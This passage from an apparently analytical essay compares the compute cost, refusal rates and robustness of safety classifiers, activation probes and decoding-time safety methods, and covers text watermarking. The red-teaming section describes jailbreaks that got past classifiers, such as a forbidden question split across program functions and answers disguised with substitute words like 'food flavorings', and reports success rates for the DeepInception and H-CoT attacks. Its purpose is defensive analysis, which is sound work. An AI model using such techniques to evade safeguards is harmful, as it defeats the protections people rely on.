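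A classifier that reads the prompt and the answer once uses the equivalent of 375 passes (1,500 × 0.25), an overhead of 25 per cent. If an activation probe, which adds almost no overhead, checks every exchange and sends 5.5 per cent of them to that classifier, the average overhead falls to about 1.4 per cent (0.055 × 25). Cunningham, Wei and colleagues observed that 5.5 per cent rate on live traffic.

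Best-of-16 requires 15 additional answers. All 16 answers can share one reading of the prompt, so the additional answers take 7,500 passes (15 × 500), an overhead of 500 per cent. A reward model that reads the prompt once and then all 16 answers adds the equivalent of 2,250 more passes, which brings the overhead to 650 per cent.

In ARGS, the reward model processes the prompt, which takes 250 passes, and then scores ten candidates for each of the 500 tokens, which takes another 1,250. These 1,500 passes double the computation, assuming that the candidates share one pass over the prompt. However, in the complexity analysis by Khanov and colleagues, the first step takes time proportional to $k n^2$ for $k$ candidates and a prompt of $n$ tokens, which implies that the reward model processes the prompt separately for each candidate. The overhead would then be 250 per cent instead of 100.

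SafeDecoding's safety-tuned copy is as large as the main model. The copy needs 1,000 passes to read the prompt and one more to reach the second token, so the overhead is about 67 per cent.

### Longer prompts, longer answers and more expensive output

With $P$ tokens in the prompt, $A$ in the answer and a small model that costs a fraction $r$ of the main one, the overheads are

$$\text{classifier: } r \qquad\qquad \text{SafeDecoding: } \approx\frac{P}{P+A}$$

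$$\text{ARGS: } r\,\frac{P+kA}{P+A} \qquad\qquad \text{best-of-}n\text{: } \frac{(n-1)A}{P+A}$$

The best-of-n formula leaves out scoring. The table applies these rules to three requests. The lengths in the middle column are the averages from the 1,000 Claude.ai requests Anthropic used to calculate its 23.7 per cent figure.

| Method | 1,000 in, 500 out | 19,323 in, 607 out | 100 in, 1,000 out |
|---|---|---|---|
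| Probe, then classifier | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Classifier on everything | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| SafeDecoding | 67% | 97% | 9% |
| ARGS, ten candidates | 100% | 32% | 230% |
| Best-of-16, before scoring | 500% | 46% | 1,364% |

Depending on the relative lengths of the prompt and answer, SafeDecoding can take less compute than the classifier or more than any other method in the table. It takes less than the classifier when the answer is more than three times as long as the prompt, such as when a user writes one sentence asking for an essay. It takes more than ARGS when the prompt is at least about 3.3 times as long as the answer, and more than best-of-16 when the prompt is at least 15 times as long. In the Claude.ai sample, the average prompt was 32 times as long as the average answer.

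These counts give equal weight to reading and writing a token, but writing usually costs more. The next table assumes that writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, and that the classifier reads the answer in chunks at the reading cost.

| Method | 1,000 in, 500 out | 19,323 in, 607 out | 100 in, 1,000 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, then classifier | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Classifier on everything | 11% | 22% | 5% |
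| SafeDecoding | 29% | 86% | 2% |
| ARGS, ten candidates | 186% | 56% | 246% |
| Best-of-16, before scoring | 1,071% | 204% | 1,471% |

Higher output prices favour methods that only process input. The classifier's overhead falls by more than half in the first column, while best-of-16's roughly doubles and is again the highest for long prompts. The break-even point between SafeDecoding and the classifier does not change, because processing input accounts for almost all the work in both.

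The figures for ARGS are upper limits, because the reward model can rate the ten candidates for a token together, fetching its weights from memory only once. If rating ten took no longer than rating one, the overhead would drop to 25 per cent in every column. On a busy server, it would probably be between 25 per cent and the figure shown.

Long conversations complicate the comparison because each new prompt repeats the earlier turns. If the server keeps the main model's cache between turns, that model has to process only the new text. The server could also keep a cache for the SafeDecoding copy and avoid most of the copy's prompt processing, but the second cache would take up as much memory as the first.

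### Why SafeDecoding's published overhead is so much lower

Xu and colleagues reported an overhead of 3 per cent on Llama 2 and 7 per cent on Vicuna, far below the 67 per cent in the worked example. They compared time per token, whereas the worked example compared computation, and a model reads a token much faster than it writes one. Suppose a model takes 0.1 seconds to read 1,000 tokens and 0.02 seconds to write each token of the answer. A 500-token answer takes 10.1 seconds in total. The copy adds about 0.12 seconds, or 1.2 per cent, although it increases computation by 67 per cent. For a 50-token answer, the same 0.12 seconds would add 11 per cent.

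A researcher with one user and one idle chip notices only the time, but a company with millions of users also has to pay for the computation. While a chip is reading a prompt a second time, it can't use that capacity to serve someone else.

Anthropic, by contrast, calculated its 23.7 per cent from token counts and prices, without timing anything, so comparing it with SafeDecoding's 3 to 7 per cent misleadingly makes SafeDecoding look several times cheaper. On the same Claude.ai traffic, with the assumed price ratio of five, the second table gives overheads of 86 per cent for SafeDecoding and 22 per cent for the classifier. The classifier figure is close to Anthropic's estimate, which suggests that the assumptions are reasonable, though Anthropic used two classifiers and its actual prices.

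The time ratio also depends on how researchers count blocked requests. Xu and colleagues report a ratio of 0.88 for a filter that rejects prompts with improbable wording, even though a filter cannot make the model write faster. Ten of the 80 prompts in the timing test were GCG attacks, and the filter stopped every GCG attack in the main results. If those ten prompts were counted as taking no time, the ratio would be 70/80, or about 0.88.

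### How well adoption follows the ranking

Anthropic put classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when its published estimate of their compute overhead was 23.7 per cent. OpenAI has used up to 16 per cent of total compute for safety reasoning in some launches. On prompts as long as Claude.ai's, SafeDecoding, ARGS and best-of-16 would all have added more overhead than either of these, and none of the three is known to be in use. So far, the evidence is consistent with the explanation that developers left out decoding methods because of their compute overhead.

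The pattern fits less well for variants of the same methods that need less computation. Token-by-token controlled decoding roughly doubled the computation with the full-size scorer that Mudgal and colleagues tested. A scorer that needs a quarter as much computation would add 25 per cent, the same as the classifier in the first table, provided that one call can rate all the candidate tokens. If writing a token costs more than reading one, controlled decoding is at a disadvantage, because the scorer has to run on each token as it is written, while a classifier can read the answer in chunks. Even so, the gap is much smaller than the one between a classifier and best-of-16.

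SafeDecoding could also use a smaller second model. One that needs a quarter of the main model's compute would add about 17 per cent in the worked example, less than the classifier adds, because the second model reads only the prompt. It would need the same vocabulary as the main model so that the server could compare their lists of tokens. Xu and colleagues used full-size copies, so their results don't show whether a smaller model would steer the output equally well. The 2025 method *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, which guards a large model with a small one, suggests that it might.

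A probe could reduce the average overhead of almost any method. If SafeDecoding ran only on the 5.5 per cent of requests that a probe flagged, its overhead would fall from 67 to 3.7 per cent. The overhead would be 5.5 per cent for ARGS and about 36 per cent for best-of-16 with scoring. These figures assume that flagged prompts are of average length, and the probe would have to classify each request from the prompt alone, before the model began to answer. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Khanov and colleagues tested this combination, but the arithmetic is the same as for Anthropic's cascade.

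High computation per request was therefore a better reason to leave out a decoding-time method in 2024 than it is now. A developer with a good probe no longer has to run the method on every harmless request. The developer would still have to show that, on suspicious requests, the method does something useful that a classifier does not.

### Google's watermark

A *text watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that software with a secret key can detect. Watermarks that alter token selection are decoding-time methods, but they are meant to identify AI-written text, whether or not it is harmful. These watermarks help test whether cost explains why developers don't run safety decoding methods, because they change token choices without the computation needed to judge the text.

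According to Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024), the company was adding its SynthID watermark to text from the Gemini app and website. The model computes probabilities for the next token as usual, and SynthID then raises some and lowers others. The detector compares a text's pattern of scores with the patterns expected of watermarked and unwatermarked text.

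Google DeepMind says SynthID does not reduce the quality, accuracy, creativity or speed of the output. The announcement includes no timings, but the claim about speed is plausible because SynthID adjusts probabilities that the main model has already computed, and the description includes no second model. On the scale used above, its overhead would be close to zero.

Google also tested the watermark on the public. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that researchers compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, and found no noticeable difference in quality or usefulness. The researchers believed this was the first deployment of a text watermark at scale.

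Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, told Axios that a watermark had to work at large scale without heavy computation, and that a sophisticated method that can't do this is useless. His statement is direct evidence that a leading developer considered computation when choosing a decoding-time method. The same constraint would apply to a safety method that ran on every answer.

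SynthID also shows that a large product can alter token probabilities without annoying its users. A general reluctance to change the sampling step is therefore a poor explanation for why Google, at least, doesn't use SafeDecoding or similar methods.

The comparison is limited because watermarking is a much easier task. A watermarking method can choose among words that would work about equally well, without interpreting the text. A harm filter has to detect a dangerous answer and steer the model towards a safe one that it would otherwise be unlikely to give. Detecting the danger normally takes a second model, which accounts for most of the extra computation in ARGS and controlled decoding.

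A watermark can also fail without changing the user's answer, whereas a safety method that misses an attack can let someone get dangerous instructions. Google DeepMind says that SynthID is less effective on factual questions, which leave little choice of words, and on text that someone has thoroughly rewritten or translated. It adds that the technique isn't built to stop motivated adversaries directly.

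### The watermark that OpenAI held back

OpenAI developed a text watermark and then chose not to release it. Commenting on a *Wall Street Journal* report, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that working prototypes had evidently existed at the company for a couple of years. *Watermarking AI output, again*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes one of the newspaper's sources as saying that releasing the watermark was "just a matter of pressing a button".

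OpenAI gave several reasons after the report appeared in August 2024. In the update that Language Log quotes, the company described the watermark as highly accurate, even against paraphrasing. But it said bad actors could trivially defeat the watermark by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking for a special character between all the words and then deleting those characters.

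Digital Trends' *An accurate ChatGPT watermarking tool may exist, but OpenAI won't release it* reports that a spokesperson also mentioned the risk of a disproportionate effect on groups such as non-English speakers. The news site The Decoder explains that non-native speakers may use ChatGPT to improve their writing, and that even a low false alarm rate matters when a detector checks large volumes of text. If a detector wrongly flagged one text in a thousand, a million student essays would produce 1,000 false accusations.

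Watermarking also posed a commercial risk. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) cites a survey in which almost 30 per cent of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark.

OpenAI did not mention computation among its reasons in these statements. A company's public reasons may be incomplete, but the "button" remark suggests the tool was ready to run. Low computation was evidently not enough to get a decoding-time method into a product. The concerns about false accusations apply to detecting AI-written text and have no close equivalent for a method that steers a model away from harmful answers. However, a safety method could also be easy to circumvent or drive users away.

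Two years later, OpenAI changed course. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, from 5 October 2026, attributes the change to the EU AI Act, which requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* reports that the company planned to begin watermarking within a few weeks, starting with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. The watermark is on by default only in the EU, but developers anywhere can turn it on for some models. In OpenAI's own tests, the watermark, textGrain, matched or outperformed the other methods tested, including SynthID.

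Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out the mechanism. At each token, the server does the following:

1. It uses the secret key and the preceding text to sort the vocabulary into blocks and to fill a table with scores that look random. The table has one row for each block and $m$ columns.
2. It spreads each block's probability across the columns, putting more in cells with high scores. Every row must still add up to the block's original probability, and every column to $1/m$.
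3. It draws a column at random and then picks a token using the probabilities in that column.

If the column is $j$, the probability of token $w$ is

$$Q(w \mid j) = m\,\pi(g(w), j)\,\frac{P_w}{P_{g(w)}}$$

where $P_w$ is the model's own probability for the token, $g(w)$ is the token's block, $P_{g(w)}$ is the total probability of that block, and $\pi$ is the amount that the server put in the cell.

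Suppose the model is equally likely to write "big" or "large", and the two words are in different blocks. With two columns, an even spread would put a probability of 0.25 in each of the four cells. The scores favour "big" in the first column and "large" in the second, so the server puts 0.4 in those two cells and 0.1 in the others. It then writes "big" 80 per cent of the time when it draws the first column, and "large" 80 per cent of the time when it draws the second. Averaged over the two columns, each word still has a probability of 50 per cent.

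A setting called $\beta$ limits how much of the model's randomness the pattern may use. The example uses about 28 per cent of that randomness, so the output still varies somewhat even when the key and the prompt stay the same. The older *Gumbel-max* watermark tends to produce identical answers to identical prompts.

textGrain pays for its design in detectability. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee consider a text of $n$ tokens in which a fraction of about $n^{-p}$ keep the watermark after editing. The model's chance of choosing a token other than its favourite is about $n^{-q}$. With a fixed number of columns and a constant $\beta$, a detector can recognise textGrain in very long texts if $p + q < 1/2$, while Gumbel-max requires only $2p + q < 1$.

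For 10,000 tokens and $q = 0.2$, textGrain would need about 6 per cent of the tokens to survive, and Gumbel-max would need about 2.5 per cent. These percentages only illustrate the gap, because the theory leaves out constant factors. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the loss to the fixed number of columns and construct another watermark that keeps as much randomness but is easier to detect.

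textGrain requires a small optimisation at each token but no additional pass through a language model. Southern reports that it caused little or no change in benchmark scores. Its designers had to balance detectability against variety, and computation was at most a minor consideration.

Anthropic has made a broader commitment for the same legal reason. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that text from all Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026 will be watermarked, wherever the company offers them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic To Watermark Text And Files Generated By Claude AI* (2026) adds that the watermark is applied at the model level, so it will be present in text from any Claude product. Anthropic's description does not establish whether the watermark acts on token selection, as SynthID and textGrain do.

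Differences in compute do not explain these decisions. OpenAI had a watermark that it considered accurate but left it unused until a law required one. A company can therefore leave out a method that needs little compute for years, then adopt one for reasons unrelated to compute. This case is weak evidence about whether a developer would adopt SafeDecoding if it needed no extra compute, because no comparable law requires companies to steer tokens away from harm.

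### Extra drafts and long reasoning

Developers also accept high overheads when they expect better answers. In 2024, for example, Google described the Gemini app as writing several drafts for each response. In the worked example, one additional draft adds 500 passes, an overhead of 33 per cent, and three add 100 per cent.

Reasoning models take this further by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before its 500-token answer, the request takes 6,500 passes instead of 1,500, an increase of 333 per cent. OpenAI's main models now include reasoning models, so multiplying the computation clearly does not rule a method out in itself. Users also wait for the reasoning to finish before they see the answer.

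The willingness to pay for reasoning does not extend to safety, because companies can sell better answers. A customer with a hard programming problem may pay more and wait longer for a correct solution. A safety method gives that customer, who has no harmful intent, an answer that is at best as good as before. Developers may therefore consider even a modest overhead high when it improves only safety, and reasoning products do not show how much overhead they would accept for that purpose.

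Extra drafts can still make safety checks look like a smaller addition, since the product has already used the compute to write them. A product that writes four drafts of 500 tokens uses 3,000 passes, including those for the prompt. A scoring model that needs a quarter of the compute per pass, and reads the prompt once and all four drafts, adds the equivalent of 750 passes, or 25 per cent. A classifier reading a single answer adds the same percentage.

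When a model reasons before it answers, the ranking depends on which tokens each method has to process. A classifier that reads only the prompt and the answer still takes 375 passes, less than 6 per cent of the total. If it also has to read the reasoning, its overhead goes back to 25 per cent. For SafeDecoding to steer the first two tokens of the answer, its copy would need to read the prompt and all 5,000 tokens of reasoning, for an overhead of 92 per cent. Steering the first two tokens of the reasoning would add only 15 per cent, but an opening such as "I cannot" might have little influence on an answer thousands of tokens later. Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on chat models from 2023, so their results do not settle whether it would.

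### Reasoning about safety inside the model

OpenAI also uses some of this reasoning for safety, an approach it calls *deliberative alignment*. Its main reasoning models learn the company's safety policies during training, then reason about what is safe while answering. OpenAI says this significantly improves on earlier safety training and makes these models safer in several respects than their non-reasoning predecessors.

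Deliberative alignment is not a decoding-time method as defined here, because training changes the model's weights and the server samples tokens in the usual way. But the model still uses computation on safety while it answers. In the worked example, 100 tokens of reasoning about a policy would add 100 passes, or about 7 per cent. If reading and writing cost the same, the model could write 375 such tokens for what the quarter-cost classifier costs. If writing costs five times as much as reading, it could write only 75, about a short paragraph.

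OpenAI has not published how many reasoning tokens its models use on safety. Its figure of up to 16 per cent of total compute appears in a description of Safety Reasoner, a separate model, and probably does not include those tokens. The number may vary widely between requests, since a model's safety reasoning can take a few words for a question about cooking and run much longer for one about toxic chemicals. A refusal can reduce computation if it replaces a long answer.

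Deliberative alignment is evidence that OpenAI will use extra computation for safety while a model writes an answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much computation the company would use for a separate safety method. The model already reasons to improve its answers, so safety adds only the extra tokens about policy. Safety would be the only reason to run SafeDecoding's second model.

OpenAI still runs small classifiers and Safety Reasoner around GPT-5, so it does not rely on the model's own reasoning to catch everything.

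## Apart from cost, what separates a classifier from a decoding method?

A classifier and a decoding-time method can need similar amounts of computation, and some of them compute the same kind of number. The main difference is that the server uses a classifier's number to continue or stop the answer, while a decoding-time method uses its number to change the answer.

Developers might prefer classifiers for five reasons other than cost. A decoding method, which steers the model's choice of words, may harm ordinary answers, be harder to adjust, fit badly with serving software or lack adversarial testing, and training may already provide most of its benefit. No leading developer is known to have said that any of these made it leave out a decoding method, but some of them can be checked against the requirements developers have published for their safeguards.

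### Stopping and steering with the same score

The closest comparison is between Anthropic's streaming output classifier and token-by-token controlled decoding, since both compute a prefix score. In Sharma and colleagues' system, the server stops the answer when the score passes a threshold. Mudgal and colleagues instead multiply each candidate token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the prefix score for the text ending in that token and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. They then rescale the results to add up to 1.

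Suppose a user asks why it is dangerous to mix bleach and ammonia. At one point in a harmless explanation, the model gives "chloramine" a 60 per cent probability of being the next word and "toxic" 40 per cent. The scorer slightly overestimates the risk from chemical names. It puts the chance of a harmful answer at 20 per cent if the next word is "chloramine" and 2 per cent if it is "toxic".

A classifier with a threshold of 50 per cent does nothing, and the user receives exactly what the model would have written. For steering, let $V$ be minus the estimated chance of harm and let $\lambda$ be 5:

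$$0.6 \times e^{-1} \approx 0.221 \qquad\qquad 0.4 \times e^{-0.1} \approx 0.362$$

After rescaling, "chloramine" has a probability of 38 per cent and "toxic" 62 per cent. The explanation is likely to become vaguer without becoming any safer. One such shift, with a KL divergence of about 0.1 from the original probabilities, hardly matters. But about 100 of them in one answer would total 10, the level above which Mudgal and colleagues saw significant signs of overfitting.

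A different error would affect the classifier more. If the scorer put both words at 60 per cent, steering would multiply both probabilities by the same factor and rescaling would cancel the change, but the classifier would stop a harmless answer. This is because steering depends on the differences between candidates' scores, whereas the decision to stop depends on the absolute score. Small errors in a classifier's score therefore usually have no effect, but a large one can deprive the user of the whole answer.

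One experiment in *SafeSpec* comes close to directly testing the two approaches against each other. Its built-in classifier gives each segment of the answer a safety score between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.4, the server deletes the segment and inserts a sentence telling the model to check whether the text is harmful and, if so, to refuse. A small draft model then writes 20 alternatives, and the server keeps the one with the highest safety score. *SafeSpec* also tests simpler responses to a low score. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

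| Response to a low safety score | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 65% | 1% |
| Stop the answer | 1% | 73% |
| Choose from 20 alternatives, no inserted sentence | 44% | 6% |
| Insert the sentence, write one alternative | 27% | 8% |
| Insert the sentence, choose from 20 alternatives | 7% | 10% |

The harmless questions come from XSTest, a benchmark of questions that sound dangerous but are not. Stopping blocked almost every attack but made the model useless for these questions. Rewriting let a few more attacks through but kept most of the harmless answers.

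The 73 per cent refusal rate is not typical of classifiers. The researchers attribute it to a noisy detector, and they chose the threshold for a system that could recover from false alarms. Anthropic sets its thresholds to flag about 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations, which are much easier to classify than XSTest prompts. The experiment suggests that stopping works well if the detector is accurate, and that a developer with a poor detector has more reason to rewrite.

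### Effects on ordinary answers

A classifier that rarely flags a query leaves nearly all answers unchanged, which a method that adjusts every token cannot do. Anthropic's probe system, for example, flagged only one query in 2,000 on live traffic.

The SafeSpec experiments also measured how decoding methods affect harmless requests on recent models. The methods tested included SafeDecoding and SecDecoding, a 2025 method that uses small models to steer every token. The second model in the table is a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason.

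| | No defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding | SafeSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: MATH problems solved | 79% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| Qwen: science questions correct | 58% | 55% | 56% | 52% |
| Qwen: harmless questions refused | 1% | 20% | 42% | 10% |
| Qwen: attacks that succeeded | 65% | 32% | 22% | 7% |
| Qwen: speed | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek: MATH problems solved | 64% | 63% | 60% | 61% |
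| DeepSeek: science questions correct | 62% | 61% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek: harmless questions refused | 3% | 16% | 3% | 12% |
| DeepSeek: attacks that succeeded | 51% | 9% | 53% | 7% |
| DeepSeek: speed | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 1.76 |

The losses in accuracy are small, and some could be due to chance. The increase in refusals is much larger. SafeDecoding made Qwen refuse one in five of the harmless questions, up from one in a hundred.

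Steering can also change qualities that nobody meant to change. When Mudgal and colleagues steered answers towards helpfulness and harmlessness, the answers became longer as well. A penalty on length corrected this but reduced the improvement.

A developer can also measure a classifier's side effects more easily. In a shadow deployment, the classifier runs on live traffic without blocking anything, and the developer counts the answers it would have blocked. Steering changes the answer itself, so the developer has to generate a second answer to each request or try the method on real users, as Google did with its watermark.

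However, a developer could steer only the answers that a probe flags and leave the rest unchanged. Harm to ordinary answers, though a good reason to avoid steering every answer, is therefore a weaker reason to avoid steering altogether.

Anthropic requires a safeguard to cause few false refusals, but that this requirement counted against decoding methods is an inference.

### Changing a rule or a threshold

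Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic also require safeguards to be flexible, so that developers can adapt them to new kinds of harm and new attacks. Anthropic can retrain a classifier from an edited constitution without changing the main model. Adjusting a classifier's strictness is easier still, because changing its threshold requires no training. The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false refusals.

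This is a clear advantage over training safety into the main model, but not over steering, because controlled decoding also leaves the main model's weights unchanged and lets an operator change $\lambda$ at any time. Mudgal and colleagues combined separate scores for harmlessness and length while the model was running, and changed how much each score counted without retraining. Ordinary preference training would have required another training run for each new combination.

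The scorer from the 2023 decoding method also kept working when it was moved to a different main model. Anthropic's activation probe, the newest classifier design, probably could not do this, because its learned weights apply only to one model's internal values. Anthropic would have to train a new probe for each new version of Claude, although training one takes little compute.

The synthetic examples could also serve both purposes. Sharma and colleagues note that the data generated from a constitution can train other safeguards, such as probes. The same data could presumably train a scorer for steering, since their output classifier already scores prefixes.

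Classifiers still have two advantages over decoding methods. A reasoning monitor like OpenAI's Safety Reasoner can apply a newly written policy at once, but it is far too slow for a decoding method to consult before every token. A classifier's threshold also controls how many requests the system refuses, which managers and customers can understand. In a decoding method, $\lambda$ sets the balance between reward and distance from the original model, which is much harder to relate to a rule such as "never explain how to make a nerve agent". Even so, ease of updating is the weakest of the five explanations, because it is a good reason to have a separate safety component whether that component stops answers or steers them.

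### Speculative decoding and serving software

Serving software is designed to produce tokens quickly for many users at once, and a method that intervenes in how tokens are chosen can slow it down. This is clearest with speculative decoding, which gains speed by having the main model check a small draft model's guesses. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) describes this technique as the lever that practitioners "actually pull" when they deploy a model.

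The standard check compares two probabilities for each proposed token $x$: $q(x)$ from the draft model and $p(x)$ from the main model.

1. The server accepts the token with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$.
2. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model had underrated, and discards the rest of the draft.
3. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one bonus token from the main model's probabilities, which the same pass has already computed.

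vLLM's *rejection sampler*, part of a widely used open-source serving program, assembles its output from these accepted, recovered and bonus tokens. These steps preserve the main model's own probabilities.

The speed-up depends on how well the two models agree. For a given token, the chance of acceptance is

$$a = \sum_x \min\big(p(x), q(x)\big)$$

In the bleach example, if a draft model also gave "chloramine" 60 per cent and "toxic" 40 per cent, the server would accept every token it proposed. Steering changes the main model's probabilities to 38 and 62 per cent, which lowers the chance of acceptance, $a$, to 78 per cent (0.38 + 0.40). With four proposed tokens, a pass yields an average of $1 + a + a^2 + a^3 + a^4$ tokens. If steering shifted every token this much, the average would fall from 5 tokens to about 3.2. A classifier does not change $p$, so the server accepts as many tokens as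 before.

In practice, the two models agree less than in this example. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Augmented Speculative Decoding with Alignment Sampling and Conditional Verification*, made generation 2.23 times as fast with an average accepted length of up to 2.39 tokens. ("Alignment" in their title means agreement between the two models, not safety.)

In SafeSpec's tests, ordinary speculative decoding ran at 1.38 times normal speed on Qwen and 1.70 times on the DeepSeek model, while SafeDecoding ran at 0.82 times on Qwen and 0.78 times on DeepSeek. An operator that switched from speculative decoding to SafeDecoding would therefore take 1.7 to 2.2 times as long to produce each answer.

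These figures probably overstate the problem for SafeDecoding. A speed of 0.82 means that answers took about 22 per cent longer than with no defence, but Xu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3 to 7 per cent in the original study. SafeDecoding steers only the first two tokens, so the slowdown should have been even smaller on long mathematical answers. The implementation may explain much of the difference. An operator could also turn speculative decoding back on after the second token.

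SafeSpec shows that a method can change the answer and still be fast. It ran at 2.06 times normal speed on Qwen, but most of that speed comes from SpecReason, an existing accelerator that has the main model grade each drafted step instead of comparing token probabilities. SpecReason alone ran at 2.14 times normal speed, so adding the safety check slowed it by about 4 per cent. SpecReason also accounts for most of SafeSpec's lower score on the science questions, because SpecReason scored only 53 per cent without the safety check.

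Steering is also mathematically compatible with ordinary speculative decoding. The acceptance rule works for any target probabilities, including steered ones, and a developer could steer the draft model in the same way to keep it in agreement with the main model. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* already uses a safety-trained draft model to guard a larger one. Mudgal and colleagues left combining controlled decoding with speculative decoding to future research.

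Public serving software gives some indication of what operators want. The guide to version 1 of vLLM says that "best_of", an option that generates several answers and returns the most likely one, was deprecated because few people used it. According to the same guide, version 1 also dropped a feature that let users supply their own code with each request to adjust token probabilities. Speculative decoding received more attention, and vLLM (2025) later announced tools for training draft models.

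However, newer vLLM documentation describes a wrapper that restores the feature for adjusting probabilities in individual requests. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* documents a similar feature in Dynamo, the company's serving framework, that can alter the scores of candidate tokens at every step. According to the same page, the feature works only for a batch of one with TensorRT-LLM, one of the engines Dynamo supports. That restriction would rule it out for a busy service, which needs large batches.

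The leading developers mostly run private software, so these details are only indirect evidence about their systems. Google's watermark shows that at least one developer's software can adjust token choices in a large product. Poor fit with serving software probably discouraged developers from using some methods, especially those that steer every token. However, this objection comes from academic researchers, and no leading developer is known to have raised it.

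### Testing against determined attackers

Sharma and colleagues list robustness to universal jailbreaks as their first requirement, and Anthropic has paid people to spend thousands of hours attacking its classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in their acknowledgements that government institutes in Britain and the United States and the research group FAR.AI also attacked various versions of the classifiers.

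This testing led Anthropic to adopt the exchange classifier. Attackers found that they could split a forbidden question across several functions in a computer program and ask the model to reassemble and answer it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". A classifier given only the answer had no information about what the substitute words meant.

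No decoding-time safety method is known to have gone through anything comparable. The SafeSpec experiments also show that a good result against fixed attacks on one model may mean little for another. In the original tests of SafeDecoding, the DeepInception attack never succeeded against Vicuna, but in the SafeSpec experiments it succeeded 44 per cent of the time against Qwen3-32B. Another attack, H-CoT, which manipulates the model's written reasoning, succeeded 80 per cent of the time with SafeDecoding and 86 per cent without it. SecDecoding cut the average attack success rate by two thirds on Qwen but did not reduce it on the DeepSeek model. A developer would need to test either method on its own model before relying on it.

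In SafeSpec's own tests, seven kinds of attack succeeded only 7 per cent of the time on average. This result calls for similar caution because none of the attackers was trying to defeat SafeSpec in particular.

Safety decoding methods may lack testing because developers haven't adopted them, rather than the other way round. Developers pay for expensive tests of systems they expect to use, and academic groups can rarely afford a prize programme with hundreds of participants. Anthropic could have run the same programme on a steered model. Classifiers also fail under determined attack, and Anthropic says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. But Anthropic has a good idea of how much effort an attack on its classifiers takes, and nobody has a similar estimate for SafeDecoding or controlled decoding.

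### What training can absorb

A developer may not need to steer a model while it answers if training can produce the same behaviour. Best-of-n is the clearest case. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, worked out how best-of-n changes the probability of each answer. When every particular answer is rare, as it is for long texts, their result is approximately

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y) \approx n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p_{\le}(y)^{\,n-1}$$

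where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$, and $p_{\le}(y)$ is the share of the model's answers that earn no more reward than $y$. With $n = 16$, the model's best possible answer becomes 16 times as likely. An answer of middling quality, with $p_{\le} = 0.5$, becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

The researchers, at Google DeepMind, train the model to reproduce these probabilities in a single attempt. Sampling 16 answers to every training prompt would be slow, so their practical version uses only two at a time. Each training step works roughly as follows:

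1. The model writes one answer. An *anchor*, which is a slowly updated average of the model's earlier weights, writes two.
2. Training makes the better of the anchor's two answers more likely.
3. If the model's own answer earned less reward than both of the anchor's, training makes it less likely.
4. The anchor moves slightly towards the newly trained model.

Picking the best of two answers from a model that already behaves like best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4. Four rounds of best-of-2 give best-of-16, so repeated small steps can imitate best-of-$n$ with a large $n$. In tests on Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, this approach gave a better balance between reward and distance from the original model than a standard reinforcement learning method.

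Google has used the technique in released models. Sessa and colleagues report using it for Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Gemma 3's reinforcement learning was based partly on improved versions of BOND, and its rewards included reducing harmfulness.

Of the five explanations, this one has the most direct support from a developer. Sessa and colleagues say they wanted the benefits of best-of-n without the extra computation when the model answers. The explanation is not independent of cost, since training is attractive partly because it moves that computation from every request to a single training run. Google also had another reason to train the behaviour into Gemma. People run Gemma on their own machines, where Google can't make them generate 16 answers to each prompt, but every copy they download includes the behaviour trained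 into the weights.

The same reasoning applies to controlled decoding. As Sessa and colleagues note, the ideal result of standard preference training is

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ limits how far the model may move from the original. This has the same form as the controlled decoding formula, with the actual reward in place of the prefix score and $1/\beta$ in place of $\lambda$. Steering and training aim at nearly the same thing, so a developer that has already trained its model thoroughly on a reward may gain little by steering towards that reward.

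However, generating several answers can remain useful after training. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) tested Gemma 2B on mathematics problems. Training the model on the best of 16 answers improved its results with best-of-n, but training it specifically for use with best-of-n improved them more.

### Why a separate check keeps its value

More safety training can make a model refuse more reliably, but the refusals still depend on the model that a jailbreak targets. The training may also be shallow. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* cites research showing that a trained model's refusal depends mainly on the first few words of its answer, such as "I cannot".

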